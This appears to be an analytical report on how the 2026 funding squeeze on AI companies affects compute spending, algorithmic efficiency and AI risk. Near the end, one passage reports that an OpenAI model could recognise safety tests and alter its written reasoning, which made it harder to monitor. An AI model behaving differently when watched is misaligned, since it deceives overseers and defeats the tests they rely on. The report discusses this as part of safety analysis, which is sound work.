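Microsoft's spending forecast for 2026 fell by $5 billion. The company spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter instead of the roughly $50 billion it had planned. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, blamed outside suppliers for delivering computing capacity late, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*. She expected spending to speed up in the first half of 2027, when the capacity arrived. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay* (2026) concludes that the available evidence points more to a delay than to a change in Microsoft's AI strategy.

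Evidence from outside Microsoft supports Hood's explanation. IREN is building four data centres for Microsoft in Texas, and satellite images from 21 October showed no backup generators or cooling systems at one of them, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which relays Business Insider. Nebius planned to supply Microsoft with about 140 megawatts of capacity from New Jersey, but the research firm Aterio expected this to be delayed into 2027. The builder there had struggled to get permits, first for generators and then for fuel cells.

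Both neoclouds later confirmed delays. IREN attributed its delays to network design changes requested by Microsoft and to the timing of supplies, according to CNA's *AI data center firm IREN delays Microsoft AI deliveries*. Nebius said outside suppliers would deliver some of its capacity in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026, according to CNA's *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump* (2026).

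Microsoft may still have become more cautious. CNA cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was stepping away from neocloud projects it considered risky and was unsure whether to sign more neocloud deals. In October it also reduced an agreement with another neocloud, Nscale, because of power delays. A manager who wants to save money may find it easiest to drop a project that is already late. But the same Bloomberg report said Microsoft was focusing more on expanding its own data centres, so it may have been changing who builds its capacity more than cutting back.

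Hood said about 75% of Microsoft's capex went to short-lived assets, mainly chips, up from about 50% a year earlier, UDN reports. That implies spending on these assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Higher prices for components such as memory account for some of the increase, and the late deliveries may have distorted the split. Even so, the roughly 30% rise in total capex greatly understates how fast Microsoft's spending on chips was growing.

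### Neoclouds under pressure from lenders

Neoclouds came under the most severe financial pressure in the autumn of 2026. CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost 18%, and Reuters reported that the cost of insuring against default had reached record levels for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and Alphabet. At the end of September, IREN had commitments to spend $18.95 billion, but its market value in early November was only about $7 billion.

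Investors were worried about regulation as well as debt. Neocloud shares had fallen sharply after the Democrats won the midterm elections, because investors expected tighter regulation of data centres. CoreWeave's shares fell 10% in one day, according to Asianet Newsable's *IREN Stock Drops After Report Says It’s Behind Microsoft’s AI Spending Delay*. The fall in neocloud shares is therefore a poor measure of how strongly investors wanted lower spending.

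Some neoclouds kept expanding despite investor pressure. CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast in November. IREN borrowed another $363 million from six lenders against computing equipment it had recently bought. Nebius expected customer prepayments and loans secured on existing contracts to cover 75% to 85% of its 2027 capex. If those loans are available, it still needs to find $6 billion to $11 billion elsewhere. Its shares fell nearly 12% in premarket trading after it announced the higher spending and the delays.

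Prepayments could weaken lenders' influence on frontier AI. If a hyperscaler pays a neocloud for capacity in advance, the neocloud can build the data centre with less borrowing, but the hyperscaler takes on more of the risk that the neocloud fails before delivering. Prepayment works only for neoclouds whose customers have money to spare. About two-thirds of IREN's contracted future revenue comes from customers with investment-grade credit ratings, so even a neocloud with Microsoft as a customer depends on companies with weaker credit for the rest.

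Neoclouds are likely to cut spending first on capacity that has no customer yet. That would leave less spare capacity that smaller developers might rent at short notice. It would affect frontier developers with long contracts less, unless a neocloud that had promised them capacity ran out of money.

### OpenAI's revenue and its smaller funding round

Anthropic's shares slipped below their $83 offer price in November 2026, but by 3 December they had risen to about $120, 45% above the offer price, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI was still looking for more money just after Anthropic had raised its own, and the same report described OpenAI's revenue as stalled.

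The report's November figure of $50 billion in annualised revenue was measured differently from the nearly $70 billion that Axios reported in September, so the lower number does not indicate a collapse. In October, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion. The higher figure had come mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud companies, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that a person similarly told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships.

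OpenAI's revenue, measured the same way, was about $50 billion in both September and November, so it had not grown in two months. In the third quarter, quarterly revenue had risen about 50%. The September figure is more certain because the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave nearly the same number in an interview. The November figure and the shortfall of almost 20% against OpenAI's internal target come from unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* uses the reported shortfall to estimate the target at about $62 billion.

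Investors also offered OpenAI less. The company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI no cumple su meta de ingresos del cuarto trimestre* (2026). This reduction is a clearer case of investors limiting a frontier developer's funding than the falls in hyperscalers' share prices.

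Raising $10 billion less did not force OpenAI to cut back immediately. The company said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so the smaller round made only a modest difference. But its $750 billion in commitments far exceeds that balance. If it paid them in equal amounts from 2027 to 2030, it would spend almost $190 billion a year, and $130 billion would cover about eight months. The payments will probably start lower and rise over time, which would give OpenAI longer to increase its revenue or renegotiate.

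People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said OpenAI's revenue stalled largely because customers were unimpressed by its latest model, GPT-6.2. Sales had surged after the company released GPT-6 in September. If they are right, pressure for returns could favour capability research, because investors who want a return have a reason to want a better model, even if they also want OpenAI to reserve less computing.

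OpenAI responded by looking for more revenue. It planned models for cybersecurity and a wider rollout of ChatGPT advertising, which had reached $3 billion in annualised revenue. Advertising can help pay for research, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to move chips from research to serving free users.

### Limits from money and limits from construction

Many of the shortfalls that companies reported in autumn 2026 had little to do with investors. ServerNews cites an estimate that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 could slip to 2027 or later because of power shortages and other problems. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by mid-year builders had started work on only half of the sites due to open by December.

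| What fell short | Apparent cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 | Late delivery of rented capacity |
| Microsoft's agreement with Nscale | Delays in getting power |
| Nebius's annualised revenue target, about two months late | Late capacity from outside suppliers |
| IREN's annualised revenue target, one to two months late | Design changes requested by a customer, and supplier timing |
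| OpenAI's funding round | Investors offered less money at a lower valuation |

Construction limits can delay the effect of tighter funding. Suppose a company has budgeted for 1,000 megawatts of new capacity next year, but only 650 megawatts can get power in time. If investors made it cut the budget by a third, it could still use just as much computing that year. If they made it cut the budget in half, it would lose 150 megawatts. The smaller cut could still matter in later years if the company stopped preparing sites that would have received power by then.

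Delays can also make funding problems worse, because a neocloud owes interest before its chips earn anything. If it had borrowed $5 billion at 18%, each month's delay would cost it $75 million in interest. Lenders who see a project fall behind schedule may then charge more for the next one. A shortage of generators in one year can therefore lead to a shortage of money in the next, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

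In late 2026, construction appears to have limited the hyperscalers more than funding did. Alphabet had more customers than it could serve, and Microsoft had money it could not spend because its suppliers were late. A funding cut would reduce their computing capacity only if it were large enough to make funding the tighter limit. OpenAI depends more on investors in the long run, but it also needs suppliers to finish the data centres where it has reserved capacity.

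### What three episodes cannot settle

No leading developer ran out of money in any of these episodes. Meta in 2022 and the hyperscalers in 2025 were still earning plenty of cash when they chose what to cut. A company that cannot pay its suppliers has less choice, so what Meta and the hyperscalers did is a poor guide to what OpenAI would do if investors refused to fund it.

A spending squeeze may have had an effect even if spending later rose. Meta's AI capex might have risen sooner without the cuts of 2023, though this can't be tested directly. Capex also measures how much a company bought, not how many chips its researchers could use. In 2026, Fortune described Meta as under pressure to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The earlier cuts could have contributed to that pressure, as could poor research decisions or the loss of good staff.

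These are also cases of large companies that kept investing in AI. Smaller companies that stopped training their own models when money became scarce would show a different pattern, but they rarely get as much attention. If many developers stopped training models, cost discipline could reduce the number of teams working on new methods even while the largest companies' capital spending kept rising.

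The autumn 2026 sell-off was too recent to have had its full effect on investment by early December. Companies may take a year or two to cut their investment fully, as they did after the dot-com crash. The hyperscalers' 2027 forecasts, normally given with fourth-quarter results early that year, will be a better test than the plans they announced within days of the first share price falls.

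## How far cheaper training can replace spending

If investors stopped a developer's computing from growing, its models would still improve, because researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with fewer chips. Common estimates imply that progress would continue at roughly 40% to 50% of its old pace if these efficiency improvements continued at their current rate. But the improvements would probably slow too, because researchers need computing to find better methods, and some methods give their full benefit only in large training runs. More efficient training can therefore make up for a modest or brief cut in computing much better than for several years without growth.

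### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing older and newer models and working out how much less computing the newer ones needed to do equally well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations measured how well each model predicted standard collections of English text. Ho and colleagues started from a formula for a model's prediction error:

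error = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula represents better methods by making each parameter and each word of text count for more every year. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two yearly gains combine into one rate.

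By this measure, the computing needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly 3x a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3x to 1.8x a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

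Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, based on their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then fitted this equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the effect of more computing, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but use the same methods. On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the computing needed fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

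The full range is 1x to 50x, mainly because k differs across the three families. The table compares them, and its last column divides the yearly gain at fixed training compute by 0.55, the yearly rise in frontier capability.

| Family used to estimate k | Efficiency gain a year (95% interval) | Capability gain a year at fixed training compute | Share of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5x (2x to 10x) | 0.30 | 55% |
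| LLaMA 2 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 0.26 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 0.40 | 73% |

The efficiency estimates differ fivefold, but the estimated shares of frontier progress achievable at fixed compute differ much less. When k is small, additional compute adds less capability, so explaining a given improvement takes a larger efficiency gain. The share is therefore more useful than the efficiency multiple for judging the effect of a funding squeeze. It is still uncertain, because the plausible gain at fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18% to 91% of frontier progress.

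In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, gives a best guess that training efficiency, including post-training, improves about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He points out that few companies publish how much computing they use. One of his papers also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

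### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates are for matching a capability that some developer has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level of capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025.

The median fall across capability levels was 16x a year, while a weighted average gave about 60x. In comments on the full post, the author prefers the median because outliers affect it less. The author expects a fall of about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

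Catching up is cheaper partly because followers can use distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of the model it copied and needed only 3% as much computing, according to Epoch AI. A leader can distill its own model into a smaller, cheaper one, but it has no stronger model to distill when it tries to advance the frontier.

The 16x to 60x estimates are therefore little help in predicting how a leading developer would cope with less money. The 3x and 6x estimates are a better starting point for that. The larger estimates are more relevant to whether a poorer company could soon match the leader's current model.

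### What happens if computing stops growing

Suppose a developer's computing grows 5x a year and its efficiency 3x. Its effective compute then grows 15x. If investors freeze its computing, effective compute grows only 3x. But capability, as Ho and colleagues measure it, rises with the logarithm of computing, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The developer therefore keeps this share of its old pace:

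log 3 ÷ log 15 = 41%

If efficiency grows 6x a year, the share is log 6 ÷ log 30, or about 53%. At 10x it would be 59%, and at 2x it would be 30%. The 53% is close to the average implied by Ho and colleagues' capability scale, where progress at fixed training compute is about 54% of progress at the frontier. But the 6x figure comes from the same data, so the two estimates are not independent.

A complete freeze is more severe than anything the large developers have announced. If computing grew about 2.2x a year instead of 5x, which is half the rate on a log scale, and efficiency still grew 3x, the developer would keep about 70% of its old pace. The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives 50% because it assumes that slower growth in computing also slows the search for better methods.

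### Better methods need computing too

All the estimates above come from years when developers were running more and more experiments. A developer whose computing power was frozen could not keep increasing the number. If each doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain twice as hard to find, and the developer runs a fixed number of experiments a year, efficiency rises by a constant amount each year instead of multiplying. If efficiency was tripling every year before the freeze, it would reach 2.1 times its level at the freeze after one year, 3.2 times after two and 4.3 times after three.

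| Efficiency after computing freezes | Pace kept in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 6x a year | 53% | 53% | 53% | 216 times |
| Keeps growing 3x a year | 41% | 41% | 41% | 27 times |
| Starts at 3x but slows because experiments are fixed | 27% | 16% | 11% | 4.3 times |

Without the freeze, effective compute would grow 3,375-fold over the three years if efficiency tripled annually. The last row is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why the 41% figure may become less accurate over time.

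Efficiency can also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more computing the models needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the design that most language models used before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate savings would have suggested a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

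Those savings were far too small to explain the roughly 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing to reach modest performance and 29 times less to reach better performance. Extending this trend to 2023 computing budgets gave a 352-fold saving for Transformers scaled by an early method.

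In one reconstruction, training efficiency rose about 2.1x a year, or 3,360x in total. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from switching to Transformers and from better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help more in larger training runs.

If this pattern continued, a developer whose training runs stopped growing would keep the savings it already had but gain little more from such methods. In the frozen-budget example, losing 88% of the growth in efficiency would reduce the share of its earlier pace that the developer keeps from 41% to about 5%. A developer might also miss a promising method whose advantage appears only in experiments too expensive for it to run.

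That 5% is probably too low for today's developers. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models and extrapolated a long way, and their experiments didn't cover better data or post-training. Gundlach's related paper, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that efficiency improves about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed. In the example, that rate would keep about 17% of the old pace.

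Better data may explain much of the rest. Epoch AI's Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, so some of the apparent savings on training are spending that has moved to another part of the budget, which investors can also cut.

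Researchers might also look for different methods if computing became scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. A developer with a fixed budget would have more reason to improve small runs, as university researchers already do. However, redirecting the research would take time, and nobody knows how much small runs can be improved.

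### Can researchers replace experiments?

A developer that can't run more experiments could hire people to design better ones. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra labour can make up for scarce computing if the elasticity is above 1, but soon achieves little without more computing if it is below 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used researchers and computing between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies can easily replace researchers with computing, they should have shifted strongly towards computing.

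Their main model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and computing replace each other easily. A second version, which accounted for how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford, gave −0.10. Frontier models were growing so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive, even as chips became cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace missing experiments at all.

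Suppose labour and computing are equally important to a developer's research, and the developer then loses half its experimental computing. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, about 62% more labour would keep research effort at its old level, but if it is zero, no amount of extra labour would make up for the loss.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed. Their figures for 2024 also look doubtful because Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute that year.

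The second version still seems closer to the situation of a frontier developer under budget pressure. Careful design can eliminate bad experiments, but researchers eventually have to test whether a method works at large scale.

### Do AI systems supply the missing labour?

Labs can use AI systems to do research work without paying a salary for each one, and they already do a lot of this, according to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

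These are the company's own figures, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Progress also doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of code written. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Individual engineers may still have become much more productive, because progress also depends on experiments, which take time and chips.

Other evidence also points to smaller but growing gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

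Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more people or chips. If that happened, freezing a developer's computing would no longer stop its progress from accelerating. Their condition multiplies three effects:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and put the first factor at about 1 and the last at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

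Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI had made research four times as productive between those releases, research productivity would have risen about 9% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required more than a ninefold increase. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI probably isn't accelerating its own progress in this way yet, though its contribution per point appears to be rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also puts current gains below the threshold but says newer systems are probably approaching it.

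Below the threshold, AI labour can still reduce the slowdown from a freeze. If each point on the index adds 9% to research productivity, effective compute in the fixed-experiments example would grow 7.7 times over three years instead of 4.3. The developer would keep about 33% of its old pace in the first year and 19% in the third. This case is generous because it relies on the fourfold estimate and assumes better AI remains just as useful when experiments are scarce.

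AI labour appears to run into limits quickly. When METR researchers had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, the agents found easy improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on human work fell more slowly. AI labour also competes with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

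### What DeepSeek's training cost left out

In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. The company based this on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. V3 was the basis for R1, the reasoning model released before chip shares fell in January 2025.

The figure covers V3's pre-training, further training on longer texts and post-training. DeepSeek stated in the report that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting data. DeepSeek's total research compute spending would be about $58 million if final runs made up the same share of it as they did of OpenAI's in 2024, or about $25 million at MiniMax's higher share.

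V3's low cost was also less of a break with the past than it seemed. GPT-4, which V3 at least matched, came out 21 months earlier and cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's Sam Altman. A fall from $100 million to $5.6 million in 21 months is about 5x a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, since GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. That is well within the range of estimates for how fast the cost of catching up falls. DeepSeek showed that a follower could match an older frontier model with little money, but not that OpenAI could have built its next frontier model for the same price.

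### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

GPT-5 is a better example of a leading developer improving its models without a larger training run. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of normal frontier progress.

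If the two models had used the same amount of compute, the average value of k would imply that OpenAI's methods became about 28 times as efficient in those five months. No developer could expect to repeat that twice a year. Much of the gain came from reasoning, which GPT-5 could do and GPT-4.5 could not. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models had the same effect as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That would leave a gain of about 2.8 times, much closer to the usual trend.

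GPT-4.5 is also a weak starting point for the comparison. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, had already scored 2.28. GPT-5 improved on o1 by 0.37 over about eight months, almost exactly the normal rate.

GPT-5's smaller training run may not have reduced OpenAI's overall need for research computing. The company had to find and test the post-training methods that improved the model, and a reasoning model uses more computing each time it answers a difficult question. Some of what OpenAI saved on training may therefore have gone to experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to a larger run for GPT-6.

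A developer short of money could still put more work into post-training instead of a bigger pre-training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. That could produce one or two good new models at a moderate cost. How long this would work depends on whether researchers keep finding improvements as valuable as reasoning.

### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce spending. When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, and total consumption may fall less than expected or even rise. Economists call this the rebound effect. In an extreme case, William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

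In training, too, developers used better methods to build stronger models instead of building the same models for less. Training efficiency improved by a factor of more than 10,000 over roughly a decade, while the computing used to train language models grew about ten-million-fold, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Each dollar bought more capability, which gave developers a reason to spend more.

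The rebound effect in serving customers can take computing away from training. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and uses 40 to serve customers and 60 for research. A better method halves the computing needed for each use, and competition forces the developer to halve its price. The amount of computing left for research then depends on how much more customers use the model.

| Change in use | Computing for customers | Computing left for research | Revenue compared with before |
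|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| Up 50% | 30 | 70 | 75% |
| Doubles | 40 | 60 | 100% |
| Triples | 60 | 40 | 150% |

If use triples, research loses a third of its chips at first. The company can later buy more with its extra revenue, though new capacity may take a year or more to arrive. If use doesn't change, research gains chips immediately, but revenue falls by half. Investors may then refuse to pay for the next expansion, which can hurt research later.

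Anthropic seems able to afford both research and computing for its customers. In the year to mid-2026, it spent much more on serving them while also giving research a larger share of the total.

OpenAI may find this harder. After its fivefold price cut, use at the new prices has to grow fivefold to bring in the same revenue, and its total revenue stalled in the autumn. If customers' use keeps growing but their spending doesn't, OpenAI will have to serve them more efficiently or raise more money from investors to avoid moving chips away from research.

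## Whether a slowdown caused by lack of money reduces risk

Most people who hope tighter funding will slow the leading developers fear that very capable AI could cause accidents, help criminals or escape human control. For them, a delay is useful only if the world is better prepared when more capable systems arrive. A slump could give researchers and lawmakers more time to prepare, but it could also leave them with less money and influence, and make developers less careful.

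### A crash as an opening for regulation

In October 2024, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community, published a post titled *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*. Ellen's later post, *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025), explained how a crash could help. Executives short of money and busy saving their companies would find it harder to fight off restrictions. Journalists would turn against companies they used to admire, and the public would be angry about the wasted money.

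A commenter in the 2024 forum discussion *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggested using the lull in lobbying after a crash to secure controls on large models, enforcement before harm occurs, and international treaties. The usual alternative is to wait for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to make governments act. Remmelt prefers a crash because nobody knows when such an accident would happen, a convincing one would mean that AI was already powerful, and governments might still fail to respond.

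A delay would give researchers more time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* calls this extra time the biggest benefit of a crash, and says researchers could probably still use existing models. But the essay assumes that the bubble bursts because language models were never close to AGI, in which case the shortage of money might add little to the delay.

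Events in late 2026 show that regulation can gain support without a crash. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, and voters sided with data-centre opponents in 44 of the 45 local ballot questions with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. Most of the fall in AI shares came after the election, and NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists the result among its causes. So the prospect of regulation helped lower share prices, whereas Remmelt expected falling prices to make regulation possible.

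The main obstacle to an AI bill in Washington is the president's veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where Democrats will have at least 250 seats. He expects more agreement on narrower measures, such as making developers protect their models from theft. A shortage of money at AI companies would help only if it changed some of these votes.

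A slowdown may also come too late to help this Congress, which sits from January 2027 to January 2029. The autumn 2026 funding squeeze would mostly affect computing capacity that arrives from late 2027, when nearly half the term is over. But a delay of about a year could push some dangerous capabilities past January 2029, when Donald Trump leaves office and can no longer veto a bill.

Lobbying is also too cheap for a slump to stop it. A $500 million campaign would be about 0.06% of the $828 billion that five technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. A company that wanted a government rescue would have more reason than usual to lobby. A reader replied to Remmelt that the US government would probably support AI companies because of competition with China. Remmelt disagreed, but would reconsider if the government offered something on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS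 Act, which subsidised American chipmaking. A rescue would shorten the slowdown, though the government could demand outside safety testing in return.

### Credibility and donations

Remmelt's post warns in part that safety advocates could not take advantage of a crash. Remmelt describes them as insular, with little experience of building broad coalitions or of confrontational protest, and too reliant on advising companies and governments from the inside. Remmelt also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI when AI companies are failing.

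Leicht argues that experts on frontier AI policy earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would improve faster than most people expected. After a crash, opponents could present falling share prices as proof that the experts had been wrong, even if the models were still improving. Leicht advises advocates closely associated with bold predictions to keep quiet for a while, because pointing out that they only predicted a technical trend would remind people of what they used to say.

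He also expects a crash to help populist campaigns against AI, which could produce strict laws that do little about catastrophic risks. Governors and governors-elect in nine states have promised or imposed pauses on new data centres, which affect 41% of planned American capacity, according to The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet*. But the Center for AI Safety points out that developers can build in other states or countries and improve their models without new data centres.

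Whether a crash discredits safety warnings probably depends on why it happens. If investors leave because AI has stopped improving, people who predicted rapid progress will look wrong, and the danger may also be further off. The November 2026 sell-off had other causes, including higher interest rates and a scandal at Nvidia. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) describes the sell-off as a verdict on how companies finance AI. Investors sold even though Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year.

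Public opinion so far does little to support Leicht's worry. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. In his 2025 essay, Leicht thought safety policy lacked a political base, partly because the left doubted that AI would become powerful. Some newly elected progressives now favour a pause in AI development. But the sell-off was only weeks old in early December, and opinion could change if AI companies struggle for a year or two.

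Donations are more directly at risk. Todd warned in his 2024 post that many donors to AI safety own AI shares, and that a crash could halve their capital. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, with 80% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. If the shares halve, annual donations fall from $50 million to $30 million. If the crash also delays dangerous AI from five years away to seven, the donor gives $210 million before it arrives instead of $250 million. The delay would have to exceed three years and four months for total donations to rise.

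Research isn't always limited by money, and later work can build on earlier results, so seven years with less money could still be worth more than five with more. Some of Todd's donors also hold stakes in Anthropic, whose shares had risen well above their offer price by early December 2026. Once these donors are free to sell, they may have more to give than before the sell-off.

### Safety work in a company short of money

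Safety teams bring in little revenue, so a company that needs to save money might cut them. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, while it was investing heavily in OpenAI. That team advised product designers rather than studying catastrophic risks, and Microsoft kept its central responsible AI office. Remmelt mentions that OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI was growing quickly at the time and could still raise money, so a cash shortage probably didn't cause the closure.

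Delaying a model can cost a developer much more than employing safety staff. Anthropic's near-term computing commitments come to about $8 billion every six weeks. OpenAI's reported commitments would average about $22 billion every six weeks if spread over 2027 to 2030, which is more than it was trying to raise from investors. A delay costs less than these figures because the developer can still use the chips for customers or experiments. But a company that needs a new model to attract customers has a strong reason to shorten its tests.

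A hurried developer could also pass its own tests and miss a problem. In one OpenAI safety test, the share of outcomes in which the model misbehaved fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, partly because the model could recognise tests and change its explanations. OpenAI needed other tests to discover this, and a company short of time might skip them.

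Anthropic did the opposite on 30 November 2026, when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

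The delay was long enough to matter. Training had been due to start in November, and only a few months often separate the leading American developers, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But the rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors wanted the delay. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption may have made its technology look more valuable. Anthropic had also raised more than $80 billion that month, so its decision is a poor guide to how a company would behave if it could not pay its suppliers.

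A shortage of money could still leave each model better tested. If a developer cuts its safety staff by 20% but trains half as many new models, it has 60% more safety staff time for each one. But managers would have to cut capability research more than safety work, and investors who want better products would probably prefer the opposite.

### Cheap chips after a bust

A slump could leave a stock of unused chips, or compute overhang, which would speed up progress later. People who expect this often compare AI with the internet. Telecoms companies laid too much optical fibre in the 1990s, and newcomers bought it cheaply after the dot-com crash. The Indian Express column predicts that installed AI infrastructure will help later businesses in a similar way.

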